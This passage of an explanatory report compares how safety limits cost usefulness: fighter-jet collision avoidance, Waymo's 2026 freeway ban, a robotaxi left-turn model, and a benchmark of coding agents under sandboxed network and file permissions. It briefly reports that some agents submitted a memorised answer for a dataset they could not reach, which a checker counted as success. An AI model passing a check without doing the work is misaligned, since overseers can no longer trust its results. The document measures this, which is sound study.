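The formula also shows why Skoog calls time a better metric than distance. A fixed floor of 287 metres would trigger a recovery 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment in the steep dive, but almost 8 seconds before it in the shallow dive. It would also ban all level flight below 287 metres, even over flat ground, where no collision is imminent.

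A weaker pull-up has a similar effect to a larger margin. In a 2 g pull-up, only about 1 g curves the flight path upward, so the aircraft loses 546 metres recovering from the 30° dive instead of 137, not counting any margin.

### Test results, rescues and the remaining accidents

The main flight-test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports over 141 flight hours, and Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. A Lockheed engineer on the last flight, which included low flying over desert and mountains, saw no nuisance activations.

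Neither account gives a nuisance rate per flight hour, and the programme was too short to show that the rate was very low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) say that some nuisance activations are to be expected on military aircraft because of technical limits and the demands of combat. Their team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35.

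The rescues are better documented. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service. In one early rescue, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. It rolled upright and climbed with less than four seconds left before impact.

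In a case like this the restriction takes nothing useful away, because the path it blocks would have ended in a crash.

The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. This is a design figure based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service. The system cannot prevent most other kinds of crash, because the recovery it predicts assumes a working aircraft. For example, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) describes an F-16 that crashed after partly losing power. LeClair and colleagues also give the example of a system that switches itself off when the landing gear is down, so it cannot prevent crashes in that state.

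Pilots could also offset some of the added safety by flying more aggressively. Lyons and colleagues warn that those who trust the system too much may do this, and that the arrowheads could help them by showing how close they are to the limit.

Much of the burden of Auto GCAS was engineering work and delay. Research began in 1984, but the system didn't enter service until 2014, and all 34 accidents counted above happened between those years. Other air forces are still waiting for it. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation, according to the newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*, 2026). The United States released new flight-control software for testing that July.

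### Collision alerts on airliners

Airliners carry a related system, TCAS II, which detects other aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, so a needless alert distracts them and may cause an unnecessary change of height. Predicting a collision is harder for TCAS II than for Auto GCAS because other aircraft may turn or level off, while terrain is fixed. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that in the first large-scale field tests, TCAS II issued instructions to aircraft that were already properly separated. Operations on parallel runways also set off alerts.

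Its successor, ACAS X, handles this uncertainty with a Markov decision process, the same kind of model engineers use to build shields for learning agents. The model assigns a probability to each of a range of movements the other aircraft might make, so the designers can weigh the risk of collision against the burden of another alert.

LeClair and colleagues quote the FAA guidance limits for these systems. Equipment failures should cause no more than one false instruction per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours en route. Neither limit covers needless alerts from equipment working as designed, so they do not measure how far ACAS X has reduced those alerts. The limits indicate how much risk regulators will accept from a safety system. For failures this serious, the limit on the most strictly regulated small aircraft is one per 10 million hours, a thousand times stricter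 than the limit near airports.

Regulators judge the benefit of a collision-avoidance system by its risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 means the system prevents more collisions than it causes. But the ratio does not measure lost usefulness, so a rule that grounded every aircraft would score zero, the best possible result. LeClair and colleagues therefore propose a separate nuisance limit for ground-collision systems on light aircraft. It allows one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours in cruise, rising to one per 10 hours in continuous low flight over mountains.

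### When waiting until the last moment works

The F-16's system can wait until the last moment partly because engineers can accurately model the speed, weight and controls that determine the aircraft's path over the next few seconds. If the model were poor, the allowances for error would exceed the available 1.5 seconds and the system would have to step in sooner.

A harmless recovery must also exist. An F-16 can usually roll upright and pull hard, and the pilot then continues the flight. A slow aircraft in a steep valley may be unable to climb over the ground ahead, so NASA's version for light aircraft also considers climbing turns to the left and right. It acts only when the last of the three escape routes is about to become unusable. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 60,000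 situations and found that the system prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. Some actions have no recovery, such as an AI agent sending an email.

The harm must also be easy to define. Flying a fighter into a mountain is clearly harmful, but whether a coding agent should delete a file depends on what its user wants. This is one reason approval systems for coding agents produce false blocks. Even in aviation, harm is difficult to define near a runway, because pilots intentionally bring aircraft to the ground when landing.

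Hook and colleagues used position recordings from 8,241 Cessna 172 flights in the Los Angeles area to calculate when NASA's system would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly at least once on 34% of the flights. They counted 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or about two an hour, which is 20 times the loosest limit that LeClair and colleagues propose. Most happened near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings. The count is somewhat too high, because errors in the recordings triggered some activations and a few others were justified. LeClair and colleagues, however, had reported few nuisance activations from an earlier version after 61 hours of flight tests.

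The system in Hook and colleagues' test switched itself off over mapped runways, which cut the share of flights with an activation from 60% to 34% on one month's data. Hook and colleagues suggest extending the switched-off zone to a set distance around each airstrip. That would remove more of the needless activations, but it would leave pilots unprotected over a larger area when they fly close to the ground. A smaller safety buffer might prevent some needless activations without enlarging that area, since most recoveries in the simulations cleared the terrain comfortably.

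## Waymo's service area and the 2026 freeway ban

Auto GCAS continuously recalculates the edge of its safe envelope, whereas people define the envelope of a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, in advance. They list the roads and conditions it is permitted to drive in, called its operational design domain, and the car doesn't take trips that would go outside it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been adding to its list for years. It opened freeways to passengers in November 2025 and lost access to them a year later, so freeways are a good case for asking how much a single entry on the list adds to the service's usefulness.

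### How a road gets onto the list

Waymo needs two approvals to add a service area in California, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe on public roads. Waymo must state in its application where the cars will drive, and it may not enter a new area until the DMV approves an amended application. The Commission then decides whether Waymo may charge for rides there. It reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers, including how riders find the right car and get help during a trip.

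Waymo also tests in stages of its own, starting with trials on a closed course and then moving to public roads in phases, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). For the public-road phase on freeways, Waymo drove employees and their guests for more than a year, Axios reported in *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*. After that, only some riders got access at first.

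| Date | What Waymo gained |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | California permit to test cars with no safety driver |
| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| May 2025 | Still more of the Peninsula, and San José |
| November 2025 | Freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, for some riders |
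| February 2026 | First public rides in Houston |
| August 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle |

Waymo often has permission long before it offers service. Its 2018 permit covered day and night driving on highways with 65 mph limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), but the public couldn't ride on those highways in a Waymo for another seven years. The Commission approved San José in May 2025, and Waymo opened the whole Peninsula down to that city in November, according to its announcement *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*. The company therefore sets many of the limits on what a robotaxi can do at a given moment, and removing the regulator wouldn't lift them.

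The second approval can still take a long time. It came 50 days after the DMV's in 2024 and 63 days after in 2025. The latest extension took 266 days, although Waymo applied to the Commission only after the first 68. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee both protested that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade, and the agency also argued that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The Commission's staff ruled that these objections were outside the scope of the review. Waymo had planned to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, but the approval arrived on 14 August, a kind of delay that a count of failed trips would not include.

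Waymo now operates in 13 areas by its own count (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), while other outlets count 15 cities. Before the ban, Waymo offered freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Places without them included Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver. Waymo opened its Houston service to people on an interest list in February 2026 and later to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026).

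### Freeways open, close, reopen and close again

The first freeway rides began on 12 November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains that customers had to select a freeway preference in the app, and their rides then used a freeway only if it made the trip substantially faster. In the Bay Area, where the service covered about 260 square miles, freeways cut ride times by up to 50%. The average saving can't be inferred from this maximum.

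Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May, according to EVwire's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis and pulls them from highways*. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. The company took its cars off freeways on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to change their software.

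Waymo resumed freeway rides on 29 July, with an update meant to help its cars better recognise such scenes and choose routes, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

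The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, but the order became public only on the 17th. It covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which followed similar incidents on 18 May.

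Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped paid freeway rides in all five markets, three of which are wholly outside the DMV's jurisdiction. City-street rides continue, and so does freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter reports that the ban lasts until Waymo proves its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the DMV has given no timetable.

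The ban is coarse. Most freeway journeys presumably never meet a closed lane, so most of the trips it stops are false blocks. A narrower rule would close only the stretches with roadworks, but this requires knowing where they are, and the cars had twice shown that they couldn't be relied on to detect them. People could mark those stretches instead. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a similar DMV rule already in place for emergencies, which lets officials mark out a temporary zone that robotaxis must leave and may not enter until the incident is over. Doing the same for all freeway roadworks would take far more upkeep, and a single closure missing from the map would put workers at risk again.

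The exception for testing lets Waymo collect evidence about freeways with a specialist at the wheel while its driverless cars stay off them. SafeOpt, by contrast, can test only what is already known to be safe.

### What the closures could measure

Between its opening and the DMV's order, Waymo's freeway service ran for 188 days, stopped for 71 and ran for another 105, and then it stopped again. An experiment to measure the value of freeway access might well use a similar on-and-off pattern. With trip times, cancellations and completed rides for each period, one could estimate fairly well how much usefulness was lost without freeways.

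A simple before-and-after comparison would still be unreliable. Access was widening during the open periods, and the first closure began in early summer while the second began just before Thanksgiving. Two storms then shut the whole Bay Area service within two weeks of the ban, so a fall in November rides would reflect both the storms and the ban. Comparing the freeway markets with areas that never had freeway rides could correct for some of this. If rides fell by 8% in the five freeway markets and by 3% elsewhere over the same weeks, about five percentage points could be attributed to the closure, provided that rides in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The comparison would have to exclude the Bay Area on the days of the storms.

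The app's freeway preference allows an even better comparison. While freeways are open, a researcher could request the same trip at the same moment from two accounts, one with the preference on and one with it off, and compare the quoted times and fares. Fleet size, weather and demand would be identical. This would measure how much time and money the detour adds, but not how many riders give up on a long journey.

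It is also unclear how much of the loss the DMV caused, because Waymo voluntarily stopped using freeways in May. If Waymo would have done so again in November without the DMV's order, the order caused little of the loss at first. It would cause more if Waymo later considered the cars ready and the DMV disagreed.

### Refused trips and longer trips

A road closure can make a trip impossible or just slower. Suppose 1,000 people want a robotaxi on a given day, and the company declines any trip that would take more than an hour.

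| Type of trip | People wanting it | Time with freeways | Without freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 800 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Across town | 160 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes, and 16 people cancel |
| Long | 40 | 40 minutes | 80 minutes, so the company declines |

The company completes all 1,000 trips with freeways open and 944 without them. In the loss formula, the 40 long trips are foreclosed and the 16 cancellations are failures on a detour, so the loss is 4.0 + 1.6 = 5.6 percentage points. The other 144 people who travel across town still arrive, but each loses ten minutes, a total of 24 hours that a success rate doesn't measure.

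Average trip time is an even worse guide. It rises only from 16.8 to 17.3 minutes, because the 40 longest trips have dropped out of the average. If the company had declined more of the slow trips, the average could have fallen, making a less useful service look faster.

Declining the long trips can still be the right decision when every car is busy. On city streets, those trips would occupy cars for about 53 hours in total, enough time for 213 local trips, so accepting them would mean turning away a much larger number of local riders. The company should accept them if it has idle cars. The loss from a closed road therefore depends on how many cars the company has.

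### Limiting left turns in Manhattan

In *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, Li and Zardini (2026) modelled this dependence for a whole borough. Their hypothetical operator chooses which streets to equip for driverless cars and which trips to serve on them to maximise profit. Its budget for equipping streets and its daily vehicle-hours are limited, as is the traffic each street can carry, and no passenger's trip may exceed a set time.

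Li and Zardini estimated demand from New York's taxi records for May 2024, which contain about 200,000 trips a day within Manhattan. The records give only the zones where each trip starts and ends, so they placed each start and end at the centre of one of 63 zones. Their street map has about 4,300 junctions and 7,000 one-way links. The operator could spend $600,000 on streets and had 16,000 vehicle-hours a day.

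They then restricted left turns, which are a common cause of crashes at junctions because the car has to cross oncoming traffic. The restriction is a cap on the fleet's total for the day:

**sum over all routes of (left turns on the route × trips using the route) ≤ cap**

Whether a car turns left depends on the order in which it takes the streets, so the model has to use whole routes, and there are far too many to list. The solution method therefore starts by solving with a few routes, then adds the unlisted route that would raise profit most and solves again, repeating this until no new route helps. In effect, the cap puts a price on each left turn. Suppose a trip would earn $8, the scarce vehicle time it uses is worth $4, and each left turn is priced at $1.50. The trip is worth serving by a route with two left turns, which brings the charges to $7, but not by one with three, which brings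 them to $8.50. If a route has too many turns, the operator looks for a profitable one with fewer, and drops the passenger if there is none.

Li and Zardini solved the model for each of the 31 days, with and without the cap, and compared the trips served and the profit. Both fell significantly under a tight cap. As they loosened the cap, both recovered and then levelled off, after which allowing more left turns was worth almost nothing to the operator. The results resemble those for the gravity-well shields, where the strictest settings lost the most reward for each crash prevented. A moderate limit on a risky manoeuvre may therefore reduce usefulness very little.

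The model can't be used to estimate how much a real robotaxi company would lose. It treats every left turn as risky because the map data doesn't record which junctions have a green arrow. A real operator could exempt the junctions that have one and keep more of its trips for the same safety. The cap is also more flexible than most operational design domains, because the operator can use its left turns wherever they earn the most. A rule against turning left at particular junctions would leave it less choice.

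Other simplifications make the loss look smaller. The model ignores empty cars driving to their next pickup, although they turn left too. It also adds up profit street by street, which assumes that passengers pay extra for detours. A company that quotes fares in advance, as ride-hailing apps usually do, would have to cover that cost itself.

The best network Li and Zardini found left out many local streets and hardly changed from day to day. Of the streets that appeared in at least one day's plan, more than 90% appeared in over 25 of the 31 plans. An operator can apparently do well with a fairly short list of well-chosen streets. When Li and Zardini varied the budgets for streets and vehicles, they found that equipping more streets added little profit if the fleet was small, and that extra vehicles added little if too few streets were open. A company with too few cars therefore loses little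 profit when it is kept off some roads, but it loses more from the same ban as its fleet grows.

### When the weather closes everything

Waymo suspended its entire Bay Area service on Wednesday 18 November 2026, a week after the freeway ban took effect, because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It suspended the service again from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of a severe storm and the year's highest tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

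While a weather limit applies, Waymo can't make any trip in the area, even by another route. One full day of it therefore loses as many trips as about 18 days of a road closure that loses 5.6%. By its own figures, Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County in late 2025. If half of those were in the Bay Area, suspending service there for a day would remove roughly 17,000 rides.

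The useful trips lost were probably fewer, because city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel before the second pause and many riders would have stayed at home anyway. But those who had to travel may have needed a ride more than usual, and they were looking for one at the same time as everyone else who relied on Waymo. An estimate of the loss would have to weight these trips differently from trips on a dry weekday.

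### Prices and waits compared with Uber and Lyft

Comparing Waymo with services that have human drivers looks like an easier way to measure the restriction, since Uber and Lyft drivers can use any road. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, has published average fares for San Francisco from before and after freeways opened:

| Service | Spring 2025 | Around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
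| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from $4.85 to $2.22, mostly because Uber's average fare rose by $1.89. That increase had nothing to do with where Waymo's cars may drive. Waymo's average fare fell by only 74 cents. Freeway access may explain some of that drop, but Waymo could also have added cars, cut prices to win customers or carried people on shorter trips.

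The premium is no better as a measure of the restriction. Waymo sets its fares according to what riders will pay, and some will pay more for a car with no driver. When requests outnumber cars, the company can raise prices to balance the two, and it would do so even if its cars were allowed on every road in California. Waiting times, which Obi also compares, have the same problem. A rider's wait depends mainly on how far away the nearest free car is, which depends on how many cars there are and how busy they are. Freeway access could shorten the wait by getting cars to pickups sooner, or lengthen it by attracting long trips that take cars out of the city.

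### Trips nobody requests and crashes that don't happen

A company's records show the trips it declined, but people soon learn where a service doesn't go and stop asking. If 500 people a day want to travel beyond the boundary and 480 have given up trying, the log shows 20 refusals. The longer a restriction lasts, the fewer refusals the company records. Li and Zardini avoided this problem by taking their demand data from taxi records, which include trips that a robotaxi company would never hear about. However, taxi records omit people who can't easily take a taxi or can't afford one.

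Some of the missing trips may matter more than the average one. When a robotaxi is unavailable, someone who can drive loses a few dollars or minutes, but someone who can't may be unable to make the trip at all. Organisations for blind people were among the 29 supporters of Waymo's latest extension in California, and supporters pointed to its benefits for people with disabilities.

A count of trips also leaves out safety benefits. Waymo says its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, Potter reports. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles on some set of roads. If Waymo's 82% figure held there, a safety restriction that moved ten million miles of travel from its cars to human drivers would lead to about eight more injury crashes.

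It is doubtful whether that calculation applies to the freeway ban. The figures come from Waymo itself, and freeway miles can make up only part of them, because the company carried passengers only on urban and suburban streets until November 2025. The average is also weak evidence about the danger that concerned the DMV, a car driving among people at work on a closed road. Many riders also stay with Waymo instead of switching to human drivers, and take a longer route on city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians than a freeway. Measuring the net effect on safety would require Waymo's crash rates for each type of road and data on how its freeway passengers travelled instead.

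## Coding agents under enterprise security settings

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. Unlike a day of robotaxi trips, which can't be rerun with freeways closed instead of open, a coding agent's task is easy to repeat under different restrictions. Researchers can copy the computer, set the same task again and change only the permissions. Davidovich and colleagues did this for Boundary-Bench with 12 model-harness bundles, 89 tasks and three levels of restriction. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

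The tasks come from a standard test of coding agents. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), each has its own computer environment, a human-written solution and automated checks. The tasks include building a compiler, recovering lost work from a code repository and setting up a web server.

### What the strictest level blocks

At the open level, the agent runs as root, the Linux account that can change anything on the machine. It can also reach the whole internet and write to any folder. The middle level removes only root access. The strictest level also limits network and file access.

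Every outgoing connection must pass through a proxy, which permits 205 domains and refuses all others. The permitted domains include code hosts such as GitHub and many of the repositories from which programmers install software packages. Davidovich and colleagues adapted the list from the default one for the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users of that product can add other domains (Anthropic, *Cloud environments*), but the benchmark doesn't offer that option.

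The agent can write only to its workspace, temporary folders, and the folders where its software keeps settings and caches. It can read everything else, so this limit prevents tampering but does not keep files confidential. The agent runs as an ordinary user with no way to become root, and any program it starts has the same limits.

Davidovich and colleagues call this level "NIST-derived high" because they based it on the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces one of those controls, which requires network traffic rules that "deny all, permit by exception". The control applies to systems in the catalogue's moderate and high security categories. The benchmark's settings are not a certified configuration.

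The agent gets no advance notice of these restrictions and encounters them only when a command fails with an ordinary error message, such as "403" for a refused web address.

### Which tasks remain possible

To find which tasks the restrictions made impossible, Davidovich and colleagues replayed each of the 89 human-written solutions at the strictest level. Fifty still passed. For the other 39, they tried to write a new solution that stayed within the rules, and succeeded with 32.

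The restrictions rule out the remaining seven tasks. Six require the agent to put something in a system folder that is now read-only, such as a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh requires counting the tokens in a dataset that is available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face isn't on the allowlist.

By itself, the network allowlist makes only one task impossible. This is surprising, because the human-written solutions download from 30 domains and only 9 are on the list. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately left off the other 21 so that the list would not be tailored to the test. But nearly everything on the blocked sites has an equivalent on a permitted one. For example, the usual repository for the statistics language R is blocked, but an agent can get the same packages from conda-forge, a general repository.

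Some of the 32 new solutions are roundabout. In one task, the original solution creates a user account and runs a remote-login server as root. The replacement runs a custom server inside the workspace that accepts the expected login, even though the user account doesn't exist. A task can therefore count as possible even if few agents would find the permitted solution in time.

### Losses in success and money

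All 12 bundles succeeded less often and spent more at the strictest level than at the open level. The table compares the two levels, and its fifth column excludes the seven foreclosed tasks.

| Model | Success, open | Success, strictest | Loss in points | Loss on the 82 possible tasks | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 2.4 | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 3.2 | 29% |
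| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 4.0 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 6.1 | 35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 10.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 9.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 11.8 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 12.2 | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 13.0 | 31% |
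| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 12.2 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 13.5 | 21% |

The average loss is about 14 points, and models that scored well without restrictions tended to lose less.

Most of the loss appears as soon as the agent no longer runs as root. The average loss is already 12.3 points at the middle level. Four bundles did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, but these differences were within the noise. Ordinary users can't install software in the usual way or write to system folders, so the middle level already blocks much of what the strictest level blocks.

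A network allowlist could still noticeably reduce how often agents succeed if a company used it alone. Among the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, only the allowlist breaks the original solution in 6, only the file and root limits break it in 15, and both break it in 11. The allowlist alone would therefore break 17 of the original solutions, but the benchmark always removes root access first, so its results can't show how many successes agents would lose under the allowlist alone.

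### Why Grok 4.5 lost least and paid most

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest successes, but its bill for the 89 tasks rose from $46 to $123. The seven foreclosed tasks, which it could not complete, accounted for 60% of the increase. It spent about $48 on them per run through the benchmark, compared with just over $1 at the open level. GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $7 on the same seven tasks.

Persistence probably explains both results. An agent that keeps trying is more likely to find a permitted route if one exists, but if none does, it keeps spending money until it gives up or runs out of time. A spending cap on each task would save much of that money but would also cut off some long runs that were about to succeed.

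High spending is neither necessary for a small loss of success nor enough to guarantee one. On the 82 possible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Grok 4.5's restricted success rate of 79.3% for about a third less money. In a separate test, Davidovich and colleagues moved Grok 4.5 from its usual software, Grok Build, to Codex, the software OpenAI provides for its own models. Grok 4.5 cost almost the same at the strictest level, but its loss of success rose from 7.1 points to 13.9. The loss therefore can't be treated as a property of the model alone.

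### How the extra failures happen

Blocked agents rarely report that they can't do the job, although doing so would take little time or compute. The table shows how runs ended on the 82 possible tasks, averaged over all 12 bundles. A run counts as an early stop if it failed and was among the fastest tenth of runs on that task.

| Level | Success | Out of time | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
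| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the additional failures at the strictest level are timeouts and 37% are wrong solutions. Successful runs also became longer, taking 13% more time and using 26% more tokens than successes by the same bundle on the same task.

How a bundle fails depends partly on its software. The additional failures in Codex bundles were almost all wrong solutions, while most of the additional timeouts came from the four models that ran on the Terminus-2 harness. Terminus-2 is known to run short of time even without restrictions. When Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 in *Benchmarks as Software*, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but raising the time limit for each task closed the gap. Longer limits would probably also recover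 some of the successes lost in Boundary-Bench, at a higher price.

The restrictions hurt performance almost entirely on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose 2.6 times. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the noise, and costs rose by 14%. The two groups were about equally difficult without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

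This lets companies predict a policy's effect on agents cheaply, without running an AI model. They can take jobs for which they already have working scripts, run those scripts under the proposed restrictions, and see which ones break. An agent is likely to fail more often and cost more to run on the jobs whose scripts break.

Counting blocked actions is a worse guide. About a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one block. Refused network requests make up 90.5% of all blocked actions, but repetition inflates that share. Runs that hit the network limit did so 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for runs that hit the limit on root privileges, and one run made 171 refused requests. Rough address matching suggests that 62% of the refused requests went to an address already refused in the same run. Some of these retries are automatic, since package installers usually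 retry on their own.

On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, successful runs hit more blocks on average than failed ones. Blocks on these tasks were mostly incidental, and an agent that hit one did something else.

Agents never retried after the errors for a read-only folder or a forbidden operation. Those messages are hard to mistake for a temporary fault, whereas a bare 403 could mean that one website is refusing one request. A more informative refusal might therefore save time. Anthropic's cloud product already provides one for one blocked type of GitHub query, telling the agent that the query is unavailable and naming a permitted alternative. Boundary-Bench used only bare refusals, so it can't show how much a better message would help.

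### A compiler build that still worked but cost three times as much

One of the 32 tasks asks the agent to build CompCert, a C compiler. According to CompCert's *Downloads*, building it requires the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Coq in turn needs tools for the OCaml language. The original solution builds OCaml as root and gets Coq from a specialised package repository. At the strictest level, the agent isn't root and the repository isn't on the allowlist.

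The solution that Davidovich and colleagues wrote gets round both problems:

1. It downloads the OCaml tools as packages from Ubuntu's servers, which are on the list, but does not install them.
2. It unpacks them inside the workspace.
3. It downloads the source code of Coq from GitHub and builds it there.
4. It uses that copy of Coq to build CompCert.

Davidovich and colleagues ran this task 100 times with GPT-5.6 Luna at the open level and 100 times at the strictest. The agent succeeded in about 84% of runs at both levels, but the median cost per run rose 2.9 times. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The success rate therefore does not capture the effect of the restriction, which only made runs slower and more expensive.

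Results were much worse on a second task treated the same way. It involves Caffe, an older machine-learning program, and a collection of images whose usual host is blocked, so the agent had to find substitutes for both. The median cost rose by a factor of 3.0, almost the same as for the first task, but the success rate fell from 90% to 29%. If the average cost rose as much as the median, each success cost about nine times as much as before.

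Davidovich and colleagues read all 200 restricted runs of the two tasks and attributed 97% of the extra cost to building workarounds. A company could avoid much of that cost by preparing the machine in advance. Anthropic lets users write a setup script that runs as root before the agent starts, and reuses the result in later sessions for about a week. The company would then install the OCaml tools once a week instead of once per task. Boundary-Bench didn't prepare its agents' machines this way, so a company that does should expect workarounds to add less cost than the benchmark found.

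### Checkers that rejected valid work

Restrictions can also make a correct solution look wrong. One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Restricted agents built it in their workspace and made it available to their own account. The automatic checker checked only the location where root would have put it, so it failed all 36 runs.

Davidovich and colleagues found five checkers with faults of this kind. They changed each one to accept the workspace as well as the usual location, and did not change the substantive tests. The success rate on the SQLite task rose from zero to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% at the open level. It rose from zero to 19.4% on another task and did not change on the other three.

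One of those three is borderline. The agents had to install a statistics package and use it to estimate averages, and in almost every run the averages were right. But each agent had put the package in a private folder, where a fresh session of the statistics program couldn't find it. All 36 restricted runs failed, compared with 11% of unrestricted ones. The results would still have satisfied a user who wanted only the averages rather than a working installation.

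The two successful corrections add 36 successes to 3,204 restricted runs, which reduces the average loss by 1.1 points. The figures in the large table above don't include these corrections, so those losses are slightly too high.

Another error instead lowers the measured loss by about 0.4 points. In at least 13 restricted runs of the Hugging Face task, agents submitted exactly 79,586, the expected answer, although the rules prevented them from getting the dataset. They may have memorised the number in training. The checker looked only for the number, so it counted these runs as successes.

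With both errors corrected, the loss formula shows where the average loss comes from. The restriction forecloses 7 of the 89 tasks, so f is 0.079. Agents completed about 88% of those tasks at the open level, so p1 is 0.88. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, so p2 is 0.725 and q is 0.651:

**loss = 0.079 × 0.88 + 0.921 × (0.725 − 0.651) ≈ 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14**

Half of the lost success therefore comes from tasks that became impossible and half from detours. The losses from impossible tasks would be easy to avoid in practice. Six of those seven tasks are impossible only because the instructions name a folder the agent can't write to, and a company that had locked those folders would presumably have the files saved elsewhere.

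### How far the figures can be trusted

Every figure comes from one set of 89 tasks, designed for machines where the agent may do anything. The loss could be smaller inside a company with strict security, where people already plan their work around the restrictions, or larger, because many companies would permit far fewer than 205 domains.

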